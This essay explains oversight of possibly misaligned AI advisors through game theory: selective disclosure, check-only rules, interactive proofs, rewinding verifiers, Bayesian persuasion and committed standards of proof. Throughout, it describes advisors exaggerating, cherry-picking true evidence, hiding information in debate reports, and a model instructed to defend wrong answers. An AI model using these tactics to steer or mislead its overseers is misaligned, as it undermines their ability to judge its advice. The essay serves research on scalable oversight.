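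An advisor may want the overseer to be well informed and still want to push her decision to one side. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies such an advisor when it has many true observations and can show only one. Each observation equals the state plus random noise. As in LEVEL, the advisor's ideal decision is a fixed distance from the overseer's. She knows that distance and how many observations the advisor has, but starts with no idea where the state lies.

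The more the advisor expects the overseer to correct for its slant, the more it exaggerates by picking a more extreme observation. The exaggeration stops only where observations are so sparse that the advisor can't reliably find one as extreme as it wants. If it has many observations, they become that sparse only near the edge of its collection, so even a small difference in preferences leads it to show something close to its most extreme observation. The overseer corrects for this perfectly on average, but she loses precision because an extreme observation can be a less reliable guide to the state than a typical one.

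How much the overseer loses depends on the noise. Suppose it follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve. An advisor that knows the state, has 100 observations and shares her preferences would show her the observation closest to the truth, leaving an average squared error of about 0.0002. An advisor with very different preferences would show her the most extreme observation, and the error would be about 1.6 however many observations it had. She would do better with an aligned advisor that had only two observations, which would leave an error of 0.5. But with bell-curve noise, a sufficiently well-informed advisor is always the better choice, whatever its preferences.

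Haghtalab and colleagues show that this loss disappears if the advisor commits to how it will select. The advisor can't shift the overseer's decision on average, so it does best by promising to send her the most informative observation, which for common kinds of noise is usually the one closest to its own best estimate. This doesn't conflict with the theorems about professors and approvals, because those concern commitment by the overseer. The results also assume different aims, since the advisor here cares about the state as well as the decision.

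The overseer can recover most of the lost precision by promising to adopt whatever number the advisor shows. In the Laplace case with preferences only 0.1 apart, her loss without commitment settles at roughly 0.1 once the advisor has many observations. With the promise, the advisor shows the observation closest to the state plus 0.1, and she loses only about 0.01. As in LEVEL, the promise works only if she never subtracts the 0.1 from it.

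## Refusing advice that cannot be checked, and what the refusal costs

An overseer who can check only some of an advisor's claims must decide what to do with the rest. The strictest option is a check-only rule, under which a message can affect her decision only through the claims that pass a check. She treats everything else as unsaid, so two messages with the same passing claims must lead to the same decision.

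The check-only rule differs from discounting advice the overseer can't check. In APPROVAL, suppose the advisor is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise calls every change safe. When it calls a change safe without evidence, an overseer who discounts its claim still raises her belief that the change is safe from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68, so she approves. Under the check-only rule, her belief stays at 0.3 and she rejects.

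Discounting does better here, with an average score of 0.86 compared with 0.7 for the check-only rule. But if the advisor is honest with a probability of only 0.5, an overseer who discounts as if the probability were still 0.8 scores 0.65, while the check-only rule still gives 0.7. She needs a good estimate of the advisor's honesty to discount correctly, but only a reliable check to use the check-only rule.

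The two rules also give the advisor different incentives. In LEVEL, an advisor that expects a discount exaggerates more to make up for it. Under a check-only rule, the advisor gains nothing from a lie the overseer can't check, so its best way to influence her is to find something it can prove.

### Checked facts that the advisor has selected

Even a claim that passes a perfect check can mislead if the advisor selected it. Suppose the overseer can either take $6 or make a bet on ten numbers. Each number is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to run backwards. One of the ten is drawn at random, and the bet pays $10 if a particular binary digit of its input is 1. She can't find the inputs herself, so to her the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bet is therefore worth $5 to her, and she should take the $6.

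Now an advisor shows her some of the inputs. She can check each one by applying the function and seeing whether it gives the right number. If the advisor shows her seven inputs that pay, she will win at least seven times in ten, so the bet is worth at least $7 and she should take it whatever the advisor's motives are.

If the advisor shows the overseer only five cases that pay, she might reason that half of the other five probably pay too, which would make the bet worth $7.50. But the advisor may have worked out all ten and shown her only the ones that pay. Then the bet is worth exactly $5.

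Pessimism is a good guess here as well as a precaution. An advisor that can work out only five of the inputs, and can't choose which, has a 1 in 32 chance of finding that all five pay. An advisor that can work out all ten has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding that exactly five pay. If the overseer thought these two kinds of advisor equally likely beforehand, she should now see an 11% chance that the other five numbers are still coin tosses, and value the bet at $5.28. The bet would be worth taking only if she had started out at least 84% sure that the advisor could work out only five.

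The same pessimism wastes money if the advisor cannot know the missing facts. Suppose the last five numbers come from a second function that the advisor provably can't run backwards, and it shows her that the first five all pay. The last five are still coin tosses, so the bet really is worth $7.50, and an overseer who refuses it gives up $1.50. (This assumes that the advisor did not supply the numbers. If it did, it could have picked inputs it liked and computed the numbers from them.)

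In practice, it is hard to be sure what an advisor can't work out. Limiting how long a language model may think is not enough, because it may already have done a huge amount of the relevant calculation during training. Assumptions about which problems are hard are also under growing scrutiny. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that are claimed to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. If those results hold, other researchers have a faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's encryption. An overseer who has doubts about the second function should take the $6.

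Critics of this approach object that harm is harder to measure than money. Harm depends on human values, which nobody has managed to write down precisely, so no proof checker can confirm that a piece of advice is harmless. Defenders reply that the overseer doesn't have to write her values down, because she only needs a theorem showing that anyone who follows the rule does no worse on average by their own standards, whatever those are.

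The reply works for the bet because she knows what each checked fact is worth to her. It is weaker for a software change. Even with a proof that the code meets its specification, she must still judge whether such code could do harm, and she can get that wrong even if the advisor does nothing to mislead her.

### Checking claims that are too long to read

Much useful advice does not come with a complete formal proof. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, make more of it checkable. A weak verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover questions that the prover cannot predict, and a prover defending a false claim is likely to fail some of them.

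Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Their method needs two numbers for each check. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the probability that she does it properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

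1 − c(1 − q).

She multiplies these limits together as the checks pass, and accepts the claim once the product is no higher than her chosen error level. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that her probability of accepting a false claim is at most the chosen error level, even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions. If the claim is true, the model is honest, and she has enough rounds to reach the error level, her probability of accepting the claim is at least the probability that every answer is adequate and every check is done properly.

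Zhang and colleagues' best example is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). To check a claimed product, the overseer multiplies it by a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies the same list by each original matrix in turn, and compares the results. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a wrong product fails the check at least half the time. The researchers compare five such checks with one full recalculation by a person with the same total effort to spend.

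| Method | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a right product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |

If the overseer can tolerate 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, only the five random checks are guaranteed to meet both targets. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes. With half the assumed mental load, the full recalculation would also meet both targets. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

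Other claims are much harder to check piece by piece. In another of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it. An organizer who does each check properly 90% of the time needs more than 300 random checks to cut the risk of accepting the flawed schedule to 5%. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and, if her slips are independent, misses the broken requirement only 1% of the time.

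Uncheckable remarks can still be useful in such a review. If the model flags the afternoon sessions as looking tight, the organizer might check them first. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as she reserves a fixed share of her checks for random draws and counts only those toward her error level. If half of her checks on a matrix product followed the model's suggestions, she would need 11 passes instead of 5 to reach a 5% error level, assuming she made no mistakes. This relaxes the check-only rule slightly, since an unproved remark affects where she looks, but it can't make her accept a false claim more often than she planned.

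### Language models as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which a second language model took the person's place. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about this instruction, could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku rejected 94% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defense convincing, Haiku rejected 91%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

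The same pair did worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, with Sonnet trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a revision, but only 25% of its right ones. When GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked, Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong first answers without a revision and 74% of the right ones.

These verifiers judged whether an argument held up under questioning. Unlike the method in the theorems, this involved no prescribed checks and no limit on how often a false claim could pass. An overseer with a check-only rule should give such a verdict no weight because, as the Haiku results on the harder questions suggest, a verifier that can't follow an argument may question only the parts it partly understands.

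### Rewinding the advisor

Some claims depend on many separate judgments that no formal proof can replace. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken. An expert could check the list by reading everything, but that would defeat the purpose of asking the model.

The method treats the claim as the result of a fixed procedure that consults a trusted judge many times. The model first commits to its version of the judge's answer to every question. The verifier then checks whether the claimed result follows from those answers, and asks the real judge a small random sample of the questions.

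The sample is enough only if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if some fraction ε of the judge's answers changed. The model can then produce a false result only by misreporting more than that fraction, so a sample of a few times 1/ε answers will probably include a false one. The logical steps between the answers don't need to be robust, because the model must write them in an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake over the whole record.

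Rewinding stops the model from tailoring one reply to another. The verifier saves the model's state as soon as the answers are fixed and restores it before each question, so the model can't know what else it has been asked. Guan and colleagues prove that even a model with unlimited computing power gets a false result accepted at most a third of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers this as far as the verifier likes. Unlike debate between two AIs, this guarantee doesn't need a second, truthful AI. It fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the rewinding doesn't reach.

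In one test, the judge was a small program that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The verifier had to check a claim that most of the judge's guesses named a particular digit. It consulted the judge about 76 times, whether the claim covered 256 guesses or 67 million. At the largest size, checking the claim took 12% as long as computing the answer directly, but producing the proof took about 60 times as long. For small claims, computing the answer directly was much faster than checking.

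Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proof of concept. They picked images for which the result was robust, and the verifier could have estimated a simple majority just as well by sampling guesses without a prover. They also treated the resources needed to save and restore the model as negligible, which they would not be for a large model.

Both methods take little work when a false claim has to be wrong in many places, and much more when it can be wrong in just one. The table assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the chance of accepting a false claim must be at most 5%.

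| Claim | Chance that one check exposes it if false | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix product is right | at least 50% | 5 |
| A majority result, robust to changes in 31% of the judgments | more than 31% | 9 |
| A schedule meets all of 10 requirements | at least 10% | 29 |
| A schedule meets all of 100 requirements | at least 1% | 299 |

Safety claims are often more like the schedule. One bad line can make a software change unsafe, so "every part of this is safe" is not a robust result if it rests on a separate judgment of each part. Random checks help much less with such claims, unless someone can restate them in a form that spreads any error across many parts.

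### What the rule would have done with 722 mathematics papers

Mathematics suits a check-only rule unusually well because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with a procedure for revising the papers. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

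According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. An overseer with a check-only rule would therefore have accepted at most about 325 papers and set aside the other 397. Those 397 would have included all three withdrawn papers, along with about 130 others for each of them.

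The overseer would also have had to read what the code proves. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Xena's count that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Under a check-only rule, the overseer accepts the corollary but ignores the claimed proof of the conjecture until someone formalizes the rest.

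Running the code is also not quite enough when an AI wrote it. Xena recommends further tests, partly because AI systems look for loopholes and Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on the October release. These tests are part of the check, so the rule would have delayed even the papers with code.

Most of what an overseer loses by refusing is only delayed, and the delay is getting shorter. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers, and links to instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow. An overseer could send the 397 papers back and ask for the missing code.

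Checking also helps strangers collaborate, a benefit that has little to do with bad advisors. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof assistant Lean eases this bottleneck, and its creator, Leonardo de Moura, says people can now work together without ever having met.

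OpenAI's approach was to publish first and correct later. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a false theorem wastes some time and mostly affects the papers that build on it. It is much less attractive when the overseer acts on the advice immediately and can't undo the result.

### A formula for the cost

Let u be the share of decisions on which the advisor's useful advice can't be checked, and v the average benefit of following honest advice on those decisions. The forgone usefulness of a check-only rule, per decision, is then

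u × v.

Suppose the overseer in APPROVAL can check whether a change is safe in 60% of cases, and the other 40% contain the same mix of safe and unsafe changes as the first 60%. Honest advice is worth 0.3 per change, so refusing it on the uncheckable 40% lowers her score by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, from 1 to 0.88. If the advisor later finds proofs for half of the refused advice, and the delay reduces the value of that half by a tenth, she loses only 0.066.

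Whether the price is worth paying depends on what a misaligned advisor would do with her trust. If h is the average harm from following such an advisor on an uncheckable decision, she gains from the rule when

(1 − α)h > αv.

The share u does not appear in this condition because it affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. For an advisor that calls everything safe when misaligned, the condition again gives thresholds for α in APPROVAL of 4/7, or about 0.96 if a wrong approval is ten times as bad.

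An overseer who refuses uncheckable advice can lose a much larger share of the advice's value than the share of suggestions refused. Suppose an advisor makes 80 checkable suggestions worth 1 point each and 20 uncheckable ones worth 10 points each. Refusing the uncheckable ones means turning down a fifth of the suggestions and losing 200 of the 280 points. This could easily happen with AI systems, since an overseer can test a routine bug fix but not a warning about a company's whole strategy.

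For some questions u is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and questions about what someone prefers, because these have no agreed truth to check against. They also exclude claims about what a program does on every possible input, although a formal proof can sometimes settle those. An overseer who applied the rule to all of these would ignore the advisor on much of what she might want to ask.

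### Steering through true, checked statements

Even if every claim passes, the advisor may influence the overseer through its choice of claims. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, with Lean proofs, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. The ten proofs are correct either way, but someone who used them to judge how often the model succeeds would make the same mistake as the overseer who sees five winning numbers and assumes that the others are coin tosses.

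An advisor may influence a decision other than the one under review. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can do both by choosing which evidence to present.

Suppose there are ten true findings, any three of which prove that the bridge is unsafe. Five point to poor maintenance and five to a design flaw. If the AI shows the overseer three that point to maintenance, she correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe. But three findings chosen at random would all point to maintenance only one time in twelve, so if she assumes the AI's three are typical, she may blame the wrong people.

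Holland and colleagues analyze a debate in which one AI reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and another AI challenges reports that are too far off. The first AI can shift each report slightly in a direction that depends on some hidden fact. A small enough shift barely affects who wins, but the information the record contains about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until there is little left to reveal. The theorems show that the first AI has considerable room to communicate something else even when its reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, but they don't show that the overseer ends up misled.

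The researchers suggest that the overseer also check the average error over many steps. With 100 steps, this catches a constant shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one that checking single steps would catch. The extra check gives the overseer more work and is aimed only at constant shifts. A shift that went up on some steps and down on others could cancel out in the average.

A stricter remedy is for the overseer to write the statements herself. She fixes a list in advance, so the advisor has no control over the topic, the wording or the order. It can only prove a statement, disprove it or fail to do either, and she doesn't need to read the proofs because the proof checker does that. The advisor can still choose which proofs to withhold. If it could settle all of the statements on a list of ten, it could produce 1,024 different patterns of answers and failures, so she should also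 decide in advance how she will respond to a failure.

This prevents most of the steering, but it also restricts the advisor to questions the overseer has already thought of. If the bridge has a fault not on her list, an honest advisor has no way to tell her.

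## Bayesian persuasion: committing to a stricter standard of proof

An overseer who can't think of every question may have to let the advisor decide what to test. In Bayesian persuasion, the advisor designs the test, but the overseer knows how it works and always sees the result. Even so, the advisor in APPROVAL can get 60% of changes approved when only 30% are safe.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution, the advisor picks a test that passes every safe change and three in seven unsafe ones. The test then passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all changes, and half of those are unsafe. After a pass, the overseer believes the change is safe with probability 0.5, so she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she approves. If she rejected when indifferent, the advisor could pass slightly fewer unsafe changes, which would make approving the better choice. *Perfect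 Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) proves that such ties typically make no difference to what the advisor can achieve.

The overseer correctly approves the 30% of changes that are safe and correctly rejects the 40% that fail the test, so she scores 0.7, the same as she would without advice. The advisor has only changed her mistakes from rejecting the safe 30% to approving an equal number of unsafe changes. She knows this, but ignoring the results would not raise her score.

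This does not necessarily count as manipulation, because the advisor may not know which passing changes are unsafe either. It chose a test that does not distinguish them from the safe ones.

### The geometry behind the 60%

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best test by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis is the overseer's belief that the change is safe, and the vertical axis is the advisor's payoff, which is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A test with two results leads to two beliefs, which must average 0.3. The advisor's expected payoff is therefore the height, at 0.3, of the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. The best line runs from the point (0, 0) to the point (0.5, 1). At a prior of μ up to 0.5, its height is

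V(μ) = 2μ,

which is 0.6 when μ is 0.3.

For other problems, the method is to draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the whole graph and read off its height at the prior. In APPROVAL, the best test leaves the overseer certain whenever she rejects and only just willing to approve whenever she approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that versions of both properties hold quite generally. The second property explains why she gains nothing, since the advisor doesn't benefit from making her more confident than she needs to be to approve.

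Having more at stake doesn't help her either. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad, she approves only when the change is safe with probability at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The advisor then supplies a much better test, so unsafe changes that she approves make up only 3% of all proposals. But these approvals now do so much damage that she again scores exactly 0.7.

### What a committed standard changes

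The overseer can do better by committing to a standard of proof t above 0.5. She announces that she will approve a change only if, given the evidence, it is safe with probability at least t. The jump in the advisor's graph then moves from 0.5 to t. The best line now rises from (0, 0) to (t, 1), so its height at 0.3 is 0.3/t.

The advisor still passes every safe change, and it lets through as many unsafe ones as the standard allows. Approved changes are therefore safe with probability exactly t. All the safe changes are among them, so approvals × t = 0.3, and approvals make up 0.3/t of all proposals. A share 1 − t of these are unsafe, which gives an error rate of

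0.3(1 − t)/t.

Her score is 1 minus this.

| Standard t | Unsafe changes that pass | Proposals approved | Unsafe changes approved, as a share of proposals | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 7 | 40% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 21 | 33% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 1 | none | 30% | 0% | 1.00 |

If the overseer commits to a standard of 1, approving only changes that are certain to be safe, an advisor that only wants approvals will give her everything a perfectly honest one could, because it would rather have 30% of its proposals approved than none. This works only if perfect tests exist and she can resist lowering the standard when a change looks safe with a probability of 0.6.

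If approved changes are safe with probability at least t and only 30% of changes are safe, no advisor can get more than 0.3/t of its proposals approved, whatever form its messages take. This limit doesn't depend on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but it does require the overseer to judge the evidence correctly. She has to know how often the test passes unsafe changes, which may be hard to work out for a test suite that an AI system wrote.

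A stricter standard also gives the overseer some protection if her prior is wrong. Suppose she believes that 30% of changes are safe but the real figure is 20%. With a standard of 0.5, the advisor's test passes three in seven unsafe changes and she scores 0.66, less than the 0.8 she would get by rejecting everything. With a standard of 0.75, she scores 0.89.

### When no test can prove that much

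Even the best available test may not prove that a change is safe. Suppose it passes every safe change and one in 21 unsafe changes, so that a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.9 and nothing can raise it further. The overseer then scores about 0.97 with a standard of 0.9. Any higher standard blocks every change, including the safe ones, and her score drops back to 0.7.

So setting the standard slightly too high hurts her much more than setting it slightly too low. A standard of 0.85 instead of 0.9 lowers her score by only 0.02, while a standard of 0.91 lowers it by 0.27. If she doesn't know the limit, she should aim well below her best guess.

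For example, suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A standard of t is then attainable with probability 2(1 − t), and when it is attainable, she scores 0.6 − 0.3/t more than she would without advice. Her expected gain is largest at t = 0.71, where she scores about 0.80 on average. With a standard of 0.9 she would average 0.75, and with a standard of 1 she would gain nothing.

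To judge how good the advisor's tests could be, the overseer would do better to use outside evidence, such as the best tests other developers have run on similar changes, than to ask the advisor. An advisor that wants approvals would understate how good its tests could be.

### Making approval costly instead of promising to refuse

An overseer who can't promise to reject a change that looks good may still be able to make approval unattractive to herself. *Resisting persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2021) studies an overseer who commits to a penalty whenever she takes the decision the advisor wants. An example in their 2017 working paper uses the same numbers as APPROVAL. Lobbyists commission a report to persuade a regulator to keep a tax break. If the regulator has publicly promised to abolish the tax break, she loses some credibility by keeping it.

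A fixed penalty for each approval does not help the overseer. Suppose each approval in APPROVAL lowers her score by 0.5. She now approves only if the change is safe with probability at least 0.75, so the advisor supplies the better test and her decisions score 0.9 before penalties. But she approves 40% of proposals, so the penalties average 0.2 and bring her score back to 0.7. The same happens with any fixed penalty up to 1.

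An uncertain cost does help. Suppose that after the advisor has designed the test, a coin toss decides whether approval is free or costs 1. If the test raises the overseer's belief that a change is safe only to 0.5, she approves only when approval is free, and the advisor gets 30% of its proposals approved. A perfect test also gets 30% approved, because she approves every safe change even at a cost of 1. The advisor is therefore willing to supply the perfect test. She then scores 0.85, after paying the cost on half of her approvals. In the working paper's example, the regulator can create this uncertainty by asking for legal advice that arrives only after the lobbyists have commissioned their report.

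Tsakas and colleagues also find the best distribution of costs. With APPROVAL's numbers, it raises her score to 0.925. Under this distribution, whenever her belief that a change is safe is at least 0.5, she approves it with a probability equal to that belief.

If she can commit to those probabilities directly, she doesn't need the costs, and the rule also helps when the limit is unknown. When a test shows that a change is 70% likely to be safe, she approves it 70% of the time, so weak tests still have value to her. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 and the advisor uses the best test it can, she averages 0.85, compared with 0.80 under the best fixed standard. The advisor is indifferent between good and bad tests under this rule, so in practice she should make the chance of approval rise slightly faster than the probability that the change is safe. She must also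 be willing to reject one change in ten at random when each is 90% likely to be safe, which may be harder to defend than a fixed standard.

### What drug regulation adds

Drug approval is a well-known case of an overseer setting a standard for tests that someone else designs and pays for. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) traces how American regulators acquired this power. In the early twentieth century, companies could sell a drug whenever they liked, and doctors and patients had to judge the evidence themselves. After about 106 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, amendments let it set standards for every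 stage of testing, and to do so before the research began.

Henry and Ottaviani model these three regimes. The company pays for evidence that arrives gradually and publicly, and it can give up at any time. Under the oldest regime, it can ask for approval only once. It stops its research as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution.

Under the middle regime, the regulator can always ask for more evidence but can't commit to a standard. Because she doesn't pay for the research, she asks for more than the minimum she needs to approve a drug. The company foresees this and abandons doubtful drugs earlier. A regulator who can commit therefore chooses a standard that is stricter than the minimum but more lenient than the one she would insist on case by case. Both sides gain from the commitment because it gives the company a reason to continue research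 it would otherwise abandon.

The effect can be large. The table applies the model to APPROVAL, assuming that delay does no harm. Research is expensive enough that, with a standard of 0.9, the advisor spends an average of 14% of the value of an approval on researching each proposal.

| Committed standard | Advisor gives up when the probability of safety falls to | Proposals approved | Overseer's score |
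|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 56% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 24% | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 16% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.3 (at once) | 0% | 0.70 |

The best standard here is about 0.9, even though more research could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. Without a commitment, the overseer would always want one more test, because she loses nothing by asking. The advisor would expect the requests never to end, so it would not start, and she would be back at 0.7.

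Henry and Ottaviani also mention a more flexible rule, which McClellan worked out in 2017. The regulator plans from the start to keep the initial standard as long as the results are good enough, and to lower it if they get worse, to encourage further research. She never lowers it below the point where she is just willing to approve.

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a committed regulator obtains full information and makes no errors. If research is costly enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better by leaving the company in charge. But their measure of social welfare includes the company's profits, while an overseer might give no weight to a misaligned AI system's wish for approvals. She might also pay for its computing time. In some cases, an evaluator who takes the cost of research into account should commit to a stricter standard than she would apply case by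 case, to discourage long testing of unpromising proposals.

### Does the model fit an AI advisor?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues doubt that AI advisors can commit in advance to what they will reveal, as the advisor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does. They argue that a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a disclosure policy that outsiders can verify, so they treat AI advice as cheap talk. If they are right and the advisor in APPROVAL can't support its claims with evidence, the overseer will ignore it again, and setting a standard of proof won't help.

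However, a deployed model uses the same trained weights in many conversations. An overseer could give it changes whose safety she already knows and count how often it calls the safe ones safe and how often it calls the unsafe ones safe, which are the two numbers she would need to know about a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow include advisors that know all the facts but follow a fixed rule for reporting them, such as schools with coarse grading policies. A trained model could be similar, but only while the developer leaves it unchanged and it treats her trial cases like real ones.

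The persuasion model may also fit an advisor that has verifiable evidence but can't commit to anything. The company in Henry and Ottaviani's oldest regime never commits to a research plan, yet the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's as research gets cheaper and waiting matters less. Two lines of work from 2025 reach similar conclusions in other settings.

In Titova and Zhang's model, the advisor's statements may be vague but must be true. Suppose each change has a provable size, and exactly the smallest 30% are safe. The advisor can then truthfully say "this is among the smallest 60%" about any change in that group. Half of those changes are safe, so an overseer with no committed standard approves them all, just as she would if the advisor had committed to its best test. If she commits to a standard of 0.75, the advisor has to say "among the smallest 40%" instead, and the overseer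 scores 0.9. Truthful statements match the advisor's best test only when the advisor can prove a fine-grained fact such as size. If it can prove only "safe" or "unsafe", it proves every safe change safe, and the overseer correctly rejects the rest, so she scores 1 without any commitment.

In the other, Arieli and Stewart prove that an advisor that tests in private and shows only the results it likes can still reach the persuasion payoff in at least one equilibrium, provided it can always run at least one test and the overseer has a response that is bad enough for the advisor. When the advisor always wants approval, it repeats one test as often as it can and shows the best result. As with the seller in their product example, the test then has to be stronger than it would need to be if it were run only once.

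In APPROVAL, suppose the number of tests the advisor can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two. To meet a standard of 0.5, the advisor needs a test whose pass would justify a probability of 0.61 if the overseer knew that no other test had been run. To meet a standard of 0.75, it needs one that would justify 0.85. After the overseer corrects for the selection, the approval rates and scores are the same as in the earlier table. But she has to apply her standard to the corrected probability. If she took the pass at face value, the advisor could meet a nominal standard of 0.75 with much weaker evidence.

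*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows where this equivalence fails. In its model, the advisor commits to one public test but may run more in private. One example has three decisions, which could be rejection, a limited release and a full release, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the advisor. The overseer allows a limited release if she believes the change is safe with probability at least 1/3, and a full release if that probability is at least 2/3. If her prior is 0.3, the advisor's best public test would usually raise her belief to exactly 1/3 and win a limited release.

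But to get the full release, the advisor would then want to run a decisive test in secret and reveal the result only if the change is safe. If the overseer suspects this, she treats its silence as bad news, and her belief falls below 1/3. Dai and colleagues prove that the advisor can't get its full persuasion payoff in any equilibrium of this kind if she is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run. If she knows the maximum, the advisor can prove it isn't hiding a result by running that many uninformative tests and showing her all the results. The problem also disappears if she can only approve or reject, because an advisor that has won approval has nothing more to gain.

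Contracts might also substitute for the missing commitment. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds that an advisor that can make enforceable promises about payments can do as well as it would in suitable versions of the persuasion model. If the advisor is an AI system, its developer would presumably have to make the payments.

The persuasion model seems a reasonable guide when an AI advisor supplies proofs or test results, but a poor one when it supplies only opinions. What the advisor can prove matters more than whether it can make promises. An overseer who is unsure which case she is in risks little by announcing a standard of 0.75, because if the advisor can offer only opinions, she would have rejected its proposals anyway.

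### Who commits first

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that the standard model mixes up two of the advisor's advantages, knowing more than the overseer and moving first. Because the advisor moves first, she can only accept its disclosure policy or ignore it. In a long relationship, the two sides settle on a policy before they apply it, so she could equally well announce her own rule first. The advisor would then have to decide whether to meet her demands. A committed standard lets her move first in APPROVAL, where the order of moves decides whether she scores 0.7 or 1.

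They tested part of this argument with language models told to be rational and self-interested. They screened five models on the 62 of 87 experimental settings that had known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, passed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between their answers and the theory. The other three had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

The researchers then used the two models to simulate repeated persuasion and repeated bargaining. The payoffs added up to 2/3, so an even split gave each side 1/3. The table shows the average payoff of the side that made the last proposal over 12 runs of each setting with o3.

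| Who proposes | Bargaining | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The same side every time | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The two sides in turn | 0.40 | 0.49 |

When one side always made the proposals, it took nearly everything, while taking turns gave more balanced results. This supports the claim that much of the advisor's power comes from going first. However, the payoffs varied widely between runs when the sides took turns, and the experiment compared ways of taking turns rather than standards of proof. It also used the models to work out what rational players would do, so it provides little evidence about how a deployed AI advisor would respond to a strict overseer.

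The order of moves complicates the argument about trained policies. If a model's policy is fixed before the overseer announces her standard, the model can't adapt to it without retraining. Suppose the model has learned to supply tests for which a pass means the proposal is safe with probability 0.7. Approving proposals that pass would give the overseer a score of 0.87, but a standard of 0.75 would reject every proposal and leave her with a score of 0.7 until someone retrained the model. She would do better to publish the standard before training begins, so that the developer can train the model to meet it.

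## Randomized audits

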